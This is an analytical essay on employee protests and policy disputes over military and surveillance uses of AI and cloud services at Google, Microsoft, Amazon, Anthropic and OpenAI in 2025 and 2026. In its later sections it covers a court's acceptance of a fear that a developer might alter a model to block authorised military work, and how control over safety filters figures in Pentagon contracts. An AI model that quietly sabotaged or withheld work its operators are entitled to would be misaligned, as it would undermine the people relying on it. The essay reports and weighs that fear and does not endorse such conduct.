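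Google replaced the old objectives and exclusions with three general commitments: bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Parts of the old list remained in the text of the post.

| Excluded in 2018 | What Hassabis and Manyika kept in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where benefits substantially outweigh risks | A promise to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh potential risks |
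| Weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people | Nothing |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing specific |
| AI whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights | A promise to stay consistent with both |

Only the argument about democracies directly addresses weapons. The spread of AI explains why Google might want more flexible rules, but not why it should be willing to build weapons. A general framework for managing risk is also no substitute for a ban.

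In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, accused the company of breaking its promise. The researcher Matt Mahmoudi called the decision a "dangerous precedent" in Amnesty International USA's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI* (2025). Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the decision came a few weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a political explanation but can't establish one on its own.

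### Had the principles changed?

Hassabis has defended the revision partly by denying that it changed anything important. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), ten days after the post. In April he told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replied that Hassabis had announced the changes himself, so the two statements could not both be true.

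In fairness to Hassabis, he wasn't hiding the revision, since he told Perrigo in the same answer that Google had "updated things recently". He also said that the fundamental principle had always been to weigh benefits against risks, with the benefits substantially greater, and to respect international law and human rights. The 2018 text did include all of that.

In 2018 the ban on weapons was a separate entry in Google's AI principles, with no exception for beneficial weapons. Google later replaced that promise not to build weapons with a promise to think carefully before building them. Turner is right that, on any ordinary reading, this was a change of principle.

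Hassabis defends the change more convincingly than he denies it. He argues that the world has become more dangerous and that democratic values may not win out. He adds that capable models are now a commodity, available from many companies and as open-source software, so a company that withholds one achieves less than it would have in 2018. For custom work, he wants Google to focus on areas where it is unusually capable, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. He told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but noted that some countries were building them. He was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people to judge the trade-offs.

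Google didn't need to delete any of its exclusions to do the work Hassabis describes. In 2018 it had named cybersecurity as work it would continue with the military, and none of the exclusions prevented it from defending against biological attacks. TechSpot reports that in 2026 Hassabis still cited the same two areas when he said he was comfortable with Google's position on Pentagon work.

Google more likely removed the ban because it was awkward for a company that wanted to sell general models to armed forces. Many weapons are lawful, so a developer that lets a military use its model for any lawful purpose can't easily also promise not to deploy AI in weapons. Google might have argued that injury is not Gemini's principal purpose, but its employees could still have quoted the ban in objecting. This is an inference, since Google has not given that reason and signed its classified deal more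 than a year after removing the ban.

### Why nothing held the limits in place

Google's management wrote the AI Principles, interpreted them and could rewrite them at any time. In 2018 it promised to keep "a willingness to adapt". By May 2024, the list of exclusions in the *AI Principles* ended with the sentence "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." Google had never promised to give notice or ask for anyone's consent before changing the list, so deleting it broke no promise about procedure.

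Google also enforced the principles internally, through reviewers who worked for the management that wanted the contracts. Such reviews could still have an effect, and one reportedly led Google to withdraw from a Pentagon drone-swarm contest after the exclusions had been removed. But if the reviewers approved a contract, nobody outside the company could appeal. The 2014 condition, by contrast, was part of a contract, so the sellers could in principle have gone to court over it, though Hassabis would have had to sue his own employer.

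Staff could quote the AI Principles, as the DeepMind signatories did, but none of these promises gave them the right to see a contract, get a ruling on it or vote on an amendment. In 2018 management listened to employees because it feared what they might do next, and it gave them a public statement. If they had won a clause in their employment contracts or an agreement with a union instead, Google would normally have needed someone else's consent to remove it.

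Hassabis and Turner have drawn opposite lessons from this history. Hassabis told his biographer that he first wanted "trustless" safety arrangements, meaning they would hold no matter who was in charge, but later put his energy into "creating real trust" and having a seat at the table. He has some reason to doubt formal structures, since DeepMind's ethics board met only once. Turner wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve. The evidence favours Turner on the narrow question of how to keep a written limit in place, because Hassabis had a seat at the table in February 2025 and co-wrote the post announcing the new principles.

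The DeepMind staff who voted in May 2026 to seek union recognition wanted to stop the Pentagon and the Israeli military from using Google's AI, Fortune reports. Union recognition alone would not restore the deleted exclusions.

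## Cloud services to the Israeli military: protest when the use is hidden

Google's ban on weapons was in force for nearly four years after the company won Project Nimbus, but it had no visible effect on the contract. To invoke the ban, employees would have had to show that the Israeli government was using Google's cloud for something the ban excluded, and they could not see how the government was using it. Microsoft employees had the same problem with their company's sales to Israel's Ministry of Defense until August 2025, when journalists published a detailed account of what one military unit was storing. Seven weeks later, Microsoft switched off some of the unit's services.

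The staff's part in this is harder to judge than it was with Maven, because journalists, investors and human rights groups were also pressing Microsoft.

### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company's records show what a customer buys and the country where it stores its data, but usually not what the data contain. In a statement on its work in Israel and Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said it also could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what Israel's defense ministry did on other companies' clouds.

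A company's ignorance of how customers use its services is partly its own choice. When Microsoft investigated the ministry, it refused to open the ministry's files because it promises privacy to all its customers. The promise is reasonable, since a hospital would not want its supplier reading patient records whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But it also lets a company truthfully say it has found no evidence of misuse when it hasn't checked the files where that evidence would be.

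Critics of a cloud contract have to establish what the customer is doing before they can argue, as Maven's opponents did, about whether the company should help. Google employees who doubted the company's assurances about Nimbus could not check them.

Employees can get around this problem by objecting to the customer instead of the use. Someone who thinks the Israeli military should have no cloud services at all doesn't need to know what it computes with them. Most of the organised protest at Google, Amazon and Microsoft has taken this approach. The drawback is that it turns a question about the company's own rules into one about Israel, on which employees disagree and which managers would rather not decide.

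### The campaign against Nimbus

Israel awarded the Nimbus contract to Google and Amazon in 2021. Both companies promised to build data centres in Israel so that foreign regulators could not reach government data, according to *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, a 2026 article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

Employees of the two companies published their letter that October, after the contract was signed, and demanded that their employers cancel the contract. More than 500 workers backed the demand, according to Fight for the Future's *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers* (2021). The Maven letter had about eight times as many signatures from Google alone.

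The campaign, called No Tech for Apartheid, achieved little for years. In April 2024, a few days after TIME reported on Google's direct contract with the defence ministry, Google employees staged sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian. They wanted Google to drop Nimbus, but Google fired participants and kept the contract.

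Even managers who agreed with the protesters might have found it difficult to end the contract. Globes writes that Google and Amazon are believed to have accepted terms that make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally, and that let the government collect data more freely than Microsoft's agreements do. In October 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the contract forbids the two companies from restricting Israel's use of their products even when that use breaches their terms of service.

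If so, a company that discovered a clear abuse would have to break its contract to stop it. The acceptable use policy that Google executives cited to reassure staff would give Google very little power over this customer. The employees' best opportunity was before the companies signed, but the public letter came months later.

Amazon has had fewer protests than Google, but they have continued. In September 2025 a Palestinian employee, Ahmed Shahrour, wrote to executives and colleagues about Nimbus, and Amazon suspended him the same day and later dismissed him, according to *Amazon*, a Change.org petition supporting him. Neither company has announced any change to the contract in response to staff protests. If anything, their business with the Israeli military has grown. By May 2026, defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google within a few months,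 according to estimates in Globes.

### Microsoft's first review

Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender but continued selling to the defence ministry under what it calls a standard commercial relationship. This mattered because Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company had kept the power to enforce them.

Staff who opposed these sales organised as No Azure for Apartheid, a reference to Microsoft's cloud platform. About 1,500 people signed their petition, well under 1% of the workforce. In *Microsoft*, the campaign demands an end to all Azure contracts with the Israeli military and government, and an independent audit of Microsoft's ties to both. It also wants the company to endorse a ceasefire and protect employees who speak out.

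Campaigners long knew little more than outsiders about what the military was doing on Azure, until leaked documents began to change that in January 2025. According to DCD's *Microsoft deepened relationship with Israel's military during Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises the Guardian's report on the documents, the military's average use of Azure storage was 60% higher in the first six months of the war than in the four months before it, and its consumption of AI and machine-learning tools rose to 64 times the September 2023 level. Fortune recounts that a later Associated Press (AP) investigation found that military use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold. The two investigations probably measured different tools or periods. Either multiple could also come from a very small base, and neither shows what the tools were used for.

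But the AP had also alleged a purpose. It reported that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could then check against its own AI targeting systems. The central charge against Microsoft had therefore been published six months before the company acted on it.

According to ArcaMax, Microsoft began an internal inquiry in early 2025, after the Guardian's first report. Meanwhile the protests became more disruptive, and on 4 April two employees interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary event. In ScheerPost's *Meet the fired Microsoft employees challenging the company's complicity* (2025), organisers said that signatures on the internal petition had doubled in the weeks since, and that dozens of workers had told the campaign they wanted to quit. These numbers come only from the organisers.

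In May Microsoft said its inquiry had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It had interviewed dozens of employees, read company documents and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. Microsoft also disclosed that in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 it had given the Israeli government emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. It could evidently review this customer's requests individually when it thought the circumstances called for it.

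The campaigners were not persuaded, and a few days later they interrupted most of the main speeches on one morning of Microsoft's annual developer conference, including Nadella's. In July, 60 shareholders asked the company to assess whether customers were using its technology to violate human rights. Together they held more than $80 million of Microsoft stock, a small holding in a company worth trillions. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability* quotes their proposal, which lists "outspoken opposition from its own employees" among the harms Microsoft had already suffered. The proposal shows how shareholders can turn a staff protest into a financial argument.

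### The investigation of August 2025

On 6 August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call published a joint investigation into Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) summarises it. Since 2022 the unit had reportedly stored Palestinian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank in a "customised and segregated area" of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system recorded millions of calls a day, which officers could replay and analyse long afterwards. According to leaked Microsoft documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were held in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, although it was not clear that all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

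Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes and identify targets in Gaza. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) quotes sources from the investigation as saying that the authorities used the calls in the West Bank to blackmail and detain people, or to justify killings afterwards.

The investigation named a unit, a type of data, a date and a location, which gave Microsoft much more to check than the earlier reports had. It also involved the company's leadership. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that the unit's commander had met Nadella in 2021. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit meant to store.

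Nine days after publication, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine what it called "additional and precise allegations". On 19 August, dozens of current and former employees set up an encampment on a plaza at the company's Redmond headquarters, according to the campaign's account in Action Network's *Tell Microsoft to stop partnering with Israel's genocide*. Others protested in kayaks off the waterfront homes of Microsoft executives. A week after the encampment, seven people got into Brad Smith's office and broadcast their protest live. Ferra.ru's *Microsoft уволила двух сотрудников за «захват» офиса президента компании* (2025), a Russian summary of a report in The Verge, identifies two of the seven as current Microsoft engineers, whom the company then dismissed. Three more were former employees, so by this stage the campaign was only partly internal.

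### What Microsoft cut and what it kept

On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence concerned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions belonging to one unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith didn't name the unit, but press reports identified it as Unit 8200.

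Most of the relationship survived. In Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which the company published in June 2026, it states that it still provides the ministry with:

- software and professional services;
- Azure cloud services;
- Azure AI services, including translation.

Microsoft still helps the Israeli government defend its networks against foreign attack. Globes reports that the ministry also kept its licences for Windows and Office.

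People on several sides have described the cut inaccurately. Globes wrote that Microsoft had ended its agreement with Unit 8200, and the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation, wrote in *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians* that the company had blocked the unit from Azure. Smith announced neither. No Azure for Apartheid has since called it "cutting a single service to a single unit", in a statement reproduced in *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation* (HG, 2026). That understates the cut, since Smith listed both storage and AI services. AFSC believed this was the first time a technology company had ended services to the Israeli military mid-contract because of human rights, and nobody seems to have produced an earlier example.

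Smith also said that Microsoft was ensuring compliance with its terms, without quite saying that the ministry had broken them. But when the company's board asked investors to reject the shareholders' proposal, it told them that some of the ministry's use had violated those terms.

### Did the protests cause the cut?

Hossam Nasr, whom Microsoft dismissed in 2024, called the decision "validation that direct action works, that escalation works" in KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). The Amazon petition likewise credits No Azure for Apartheid with forcing Microsoft to act. But Smith presented the decision as the enforcement of a rule that Microsoft had applied everywhere for more than two decades. He thanked the Guardian, some of whose sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access. He acknowledged that many employees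 cared about the subject but did not credit them with the outcome.

The dates support Smith on one point. Microsoft opened its second review on 15 August, before the encampment and the occupation of his office, so those protests cannot have caused it. They may have affected what came next, since they gave the company a reason to finish the review quickly and publish something, but no document made public so far shows that Microsoft's managers reasoned that way.

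The content of the decision also suggests that the journalists prompted it. Microsoft disabled the kind of storage and AI services that the August investigation had described, in the country it had named. The campaign had demanded an end to every contract with the Israeli military and government, and Microsoft met very little of that demand.

Still, the journalists probably had help from employees. Their investigation relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents, as had the January report, and Microsoft's own staff are the most likely people to have leaked them. Smith wrote that the reporting was based "in part" on outside sources, so some sources may have been inside the company. Nobody has shown that the leakers belonged to No Azure for Apartheid. But a leak by an employee is a form of dissent even if that employee never signed anything, and in this case it probably achieved more than the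 petition.

The open protests may also have helped by prompting Microsoft to take a public position. In its May statement, published partly to answer employees, Microsoft vouched for the ministry's compliance. Once the August investigation contradicted that, the company had to correct itself or defend a claim that now looked careless.

Like the first review, Covington's investigation did not open the ministry's files, but it found evidence in financial statements, internal documents, emails and other business records. Microsoft must have had much of this evidence in May, when it said its first review had found nothing. Someone at Microsoft presumably also helped to set up the unit's segregated area. The use was hidden from most employees, and perhaps from headquarters, but the company as a whole had more information about it than its statement suggested.

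Globes offers a possible explanation. Microsoft later investigated whether the managers of its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. If they had not, the first reviewers may have asked the wrong people. The reviewers may also have focused more on whether Azure had helped to harm anyone than on surveillance.

Fear of legal consequences alone could explain the cut, without employee pressure. Because Microsoft was not a Nimbus supplier, some of the data was stored in Europe, under European privacy law. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that Microsoft found its Israeli subsidiary's activities had exposed it to possible prosecution in Europe. The August investigation made that risk concrete by locating the recordings in the Netherlands. Microsoft hasn't given this as a reason, but a company in that position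 probably wouldn't say so publicly.

Google and Amazon provide a rough comparison. Their staff had protested for longer than Microsoft's, and Google staff had also occupied an executive's office, yet the contract did not change, so protest alone was evidently not enough. Microsoft differed in at least three ways. It faced published evidence of a specific breach, its contract allowed it to act, and European regulators had jurisdiction over its data. Each difference made Microsoft more likely to act, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

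It is likely that the August investigation was indispensable to the outcome and that the organised protests contributed. Microsoft would probably have opened a second review after the article even if its employees had not protested. It is less certain that the company would have published the findings within six weeks and addressed the announcement to its employees. Nasr's claim about escalation is the weakest part of the organisers' case, because the most confrontational protests at the headquarters came after the review had begun.

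### The campaign and the contracts in late 2026

The surveillance may have continued after the cut. According to a Guardian report cited by The Decoder, the data seemed to have been moved out of the Netherlands soon after the investigation was published, and Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon. Microsoft also mentions the reported plan to use a competitor. No Azure for Apartheid alleges instead that Microsoft helped the military transfer the recordings to a data centre in Israel before opening its review. Microsoft's published accounts do not mention such a transfer, and the campaign's statement includes no supporting documents.

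In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left the company after the investigation into its dealings with the ministry. Globes reported that several managers responsible for governance had also left, and that Microsoft France was temporarily running the subsidiary. These departures suggest that headquarters took the matter more seriously than it would have if it only wanted better headlines. Microsoft has not confirmed that the departures were linked to the investigation, and did not mention them in its June summary.

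Microsoft released that summary on 4 June, the same week No Azure for Apartheid was again disrupting its developer conference. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) reported that Microsoft had promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts. Microsoft announced no further cuts. The campaign replied that Microsoft had ignored several other systems on Azure, including a registry of the Palestinian population and its movements, and Al-Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians apply for Israeli permits. The Covington investigation had covered only what the Guardian alleged in August 2025, so it reached no conclusion about those systems.

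It is unclear how much business Microsoft still has with the ministry. Shehadi (2026), in *Revealed*, reported that Microsoft signed a $125 million contract with Israel in 2024, during the first year of the war, though the company would not confirm which services it covered. The ministry's agreement with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes expected both sides to continue on a smaller scale, with Microsoft supplying mostly desktop software and other simple applications. If that happens, the campaigners will have got some of what they wanted, but the military will have moved most of its cloud business from Microsoft to two companies that have apparently agreed not to cut it off.

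When the campaign marked the anniversary of the encampment in August 2026, it still wanted Microsoft to end all its ties to the Israeli military. By December, two advocacy groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, had also complained to the Dutch data protection authority that Microsoft was unlawfully processing Palestinians' personal data at its site in Middenmeer. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that the groups submitted internal documents from a Microsoft whistleblower, which link data at the site to a smartphone app that the Israeli government runs and Palestinians use. The regulator can demand information that Microsoft has never had to give its employees, and for some violations it can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

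## The Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms and the letters of 2026

Microsoft could cut off some of Unit 8200's services because its standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out to remove terms like these from its own AI contracts. In a strategy memorandum signed on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026).

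Defense One (2026) explained that under such a clause the military's use of AI has to meet only the legal standard for its use of force in general. Legal experts told Nolan, the Fortune reporter, that American agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. The Pentagon has also not ruled out fully autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. A developer that accepts the clause may therefore be agreeing to both uses.

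Hegseth wrote in the same memorandum that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend.

### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon had already made this demand of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in the autumn of 2025. The fullest public account of their negotiations is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued after Anthropic sued.

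Anthropic was willing to do military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. During the dispute, the company entered a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). But its terms had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon asked it to drop all its restrictions, Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two.

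Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in three months of emails with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He objected to autonomous weapons on the technical ground that Claude could not do the job reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

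On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it, which Lin later took as a sign that he did not really fear sabotage.

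Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, saying the two sides were "very close".

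Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That is at least ten times the maximum value of the agreement it had with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's leaders made this decision, and Lin's account mentions no petition or threat of resignation by the company's own staff. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two limits would erode the purpose for which it was founded. Amodei may well have expected trouble from employees who had joined for that purpose, but nobody has published evidence that this affected the decision, so the refusal can't count as a success for staff pressure. It did mean that employees at other companies could now ask their own managers to match a competitor's terms.

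### Where the litigation stands

The Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the orders on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that they had also told the court that, despite Hegseth's order to contractors, contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

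By contrast, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the second designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

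That fear has some basis, because developers shape how their models behave, and a company with strong views about war might train those views into the next version. But the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would miss the problem. Michael's email is also hard to reconcile with the fear, since people don't usually hurry to sign a contract with a company they suspect of sabotage.

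For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider penalties. On 13 October, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

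### The joint letter and OpenAI's contract

In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote a joint letter asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Nearly 900 people signed it, according to Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that about 800 of the signatories worked at Google and 100 at OpenAI.

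Google and Amazon employees had also protested jointly over Nimbus, but both companies already had that contract. The February signatories were trying to stop their employers from undercutting a competitor, Anthropic. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic and punish it as a warning to others if it refused alone. If all the leading developers had refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept some limits or use weaker models, and it could hardly have blacklisted the whole American industry.

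Such a pact works only if every company keeps it, and the first to break it gets the business. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal hours after the government moved against Anthropic, although it had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits. It announced three limits of its own, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

Many people did not believe that the contract secured them. OpenAI employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

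OpenAI then changed the contract. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) quotes a revised clause that bars using its AI for "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals". The clause also covers personal data bought from commercial sources. On paper, this closes the gap in American law that worried the legal experts, but the word "deliberate" leaves room for surveillance that officials could call incidental.

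This is the clearest concession that any AI company made on a Pentagon contract in 2026 after its staff protested, but the published accounts don't show how much of it was due to the staff and how much to the customer boycott. OpenAI sells subscriptions to the public, so it had good reason to worry about losing customers. It had also made itself easy to criticize by endorsing Anthropic's position and then taking its place. Employees probably contributed, since their dissent showed the public that the deal looked bad even to insiders.

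### A brief for a competitor

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders try to inform or influence a court. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) lists Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, among them. Dean had already written on X that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, the part of the American constitution that restricts searches.

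The signatories wrote in their personal capacities and asked nothing of their employers. They argued that punishing a leading AI company would harm American "industrial and scientific competitiveness" (quoted in Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). They also warned that such punishment would discourage the people who best understand AI from discussing its dangers openly.

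Such a brief could help future protests at Google and OpenAI, though it puts no direct pressure on either company. If the courts struck down the designation, managers would have less reason to fear being blacklisted, and a company that refused the Pentagon would again lose only the contract.

The brief seems to have had little effect so far. Lin cited it twice, both times as evidence that the government's actions would discourage debate, which the government had not disputed. The employees also filed it in the D.C. Circuit, where Anthropic lost. Google signed its own deal seven weeks after the first filing, long before either court reached a final decision.

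### Google's contract and the April letter

Google had moved towards classified work in stages. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform on which its staff could use Gemini for unclassified tasks. DeepMind employees heard at an internal meeting in January that more agreements were coming, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026). In March Google added software agents that could summarise meetings and draft budgets, and Michael told Bloomberg that classified and top-secret systems would follow. Alex Turner was already trying to stop the move into classified work, and more than 100 DeepMind staff signed a separate internal letter against the use of their models for weapons development or autonomous targeting.

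On Monday 27 April employees sent a letter to Pichai. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), citing the organisers' statement, reported more than 600 signatures, including those of more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The Next Web counted 580 signatures and found that a third of the signatories had withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

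They asked Google to refuse all classified work, because nobody at the company could know what the military was doing with Gemini on a classified network. They also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees. Like the Maven petitioners, they warned of "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation.

Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a source who said Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. that day. Management can't have given the letter much thought in a few hours, but it had known about the objections since February at the latest. The speed suggests it had already decided that the objections would not stop the deal. There is no public evidence that Google hurried to sign because of the letter.

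Google defended the contract as routine. It told Bloomberg that it had amended an existing agreement to give the Pentagon access to its models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. A spokesperson told reporters that the deal extended an agreement from the previous November and that Google still supported the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

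Going from helping Pentagon staff with their budgets to serving networks that Google cannot see into is a bigger change than "amendment" suggests, though the word may be legally correct. Google was less defensive in a memo to employees, writing that it "proudly" works with the American military and would continue to.

By 4 May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to the anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. Roughly 400 of those people signed after it was too late to prevent the deal. The Maven petition had also grown after management's first refusal, but Google had yet to decide whether to renew that contract. In 2026 the researcher mostly hoped that employees could use "the little leverage that exists" to get more openness from management, a more modest goal than their original request that Google turn the contract down.

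### The two contracts compared

The public knows both contracts only in part. OpenAI published some of its terms, and The Information, a technology news site, reported the main clauses of Google's. This is how they compare in the accounts by The Decoder, Nolan, SiliconANGLE and The Next Web:

| Term | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful uses | "Any lawful government purpose" |
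| Domestic surveillance | Revised clause forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | The system "is not intended for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | One of the company's stated limits; exact clause not reported | "Not intended for" them without "appropriate human oversight" |
| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps full control | Google must help adjust them when the government asks |
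| Veto over military decisions | No clause reported | Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful decisions |

The most important difference between OpenAI's and Google's contracts is their wording on surveillance. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the military would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance. Google's contract contains no such guarantee. Bullock reads its phrase "not intended for, and should not be used for" as meaning only that Google would dislike such a use.

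The organisers of the April letter told AFP that Google had proposed language that would prevent domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human control. If their account is correct, Google accepted a statement of intent after asking for a prohibition.

The phrase "appropriate human oversight" is weak even as a statement of intent. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that it need not mean a person intervenes between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

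Safety filters are software that blocks certain requests or answers. Google must help adjust them, so it can't use them to hold the Pentagon to limits that aren't in the contract. OpenAI kept control of what it calls its safety stack, so in principle it could keep a block that the military wanted removed. This control may matter less in practice, because OpenAI would have trouble finding out whether the block worked on an isolated network. The D.C. Circuit's ruling could weaken it further. Katsas accepted that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier it reasonably fears will stop a model from doing authorised work, and the Pentagon might have that fear about a supplier that refused to remove a safety filter.

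Google's disclaimer of any veto seems to respond to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which Hegseth had accused of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The accusation was exaggerated. When Michael had to explain it in court, he cited a meeting at which Anthropic said the military would have to call for permission for an exception to one of the two limits. Still, a commander would understandably not want to call a software company for permission during a battle. The disclaimer covers only lawful decisions, so Google could still object to an unlawful one if it somehow learned of it.

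Bullock cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract is public and that other clauses might undercut its assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence still judged Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

### Did staff pressure produce the better terms?

Google's contract is no stricter than OpenAI's, although about eight times as many people signed the February letter at Google as at OpenAI, and several hundred signed again in April. OpenAI's 100 signatories were a larger share of its much smaller staff, but the comparison still gives little support to the idea that signatures alone lead to better contract terms.

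OpenAI described its control of the safety stack when it announced the original deal in February, before the backlash, so the backlash can't have produced that term. The surveillance clause quoted by SiliconANGLE came after the backlash and dealt with one of the main complaints. So pressure from staff and customers probably explains the revised clause, but not the whole difference between the contracts.

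OpenAI also had a better bargaining position than Google. It negotiated just as the Pentagon was expelling Anthropic and badly needed another advanced model for its classified systems. By late April the Pentagon had OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI under contract, so it could be stricter with Google. This would explain Google's weaker terms even if employees at both companies had kept quiet.

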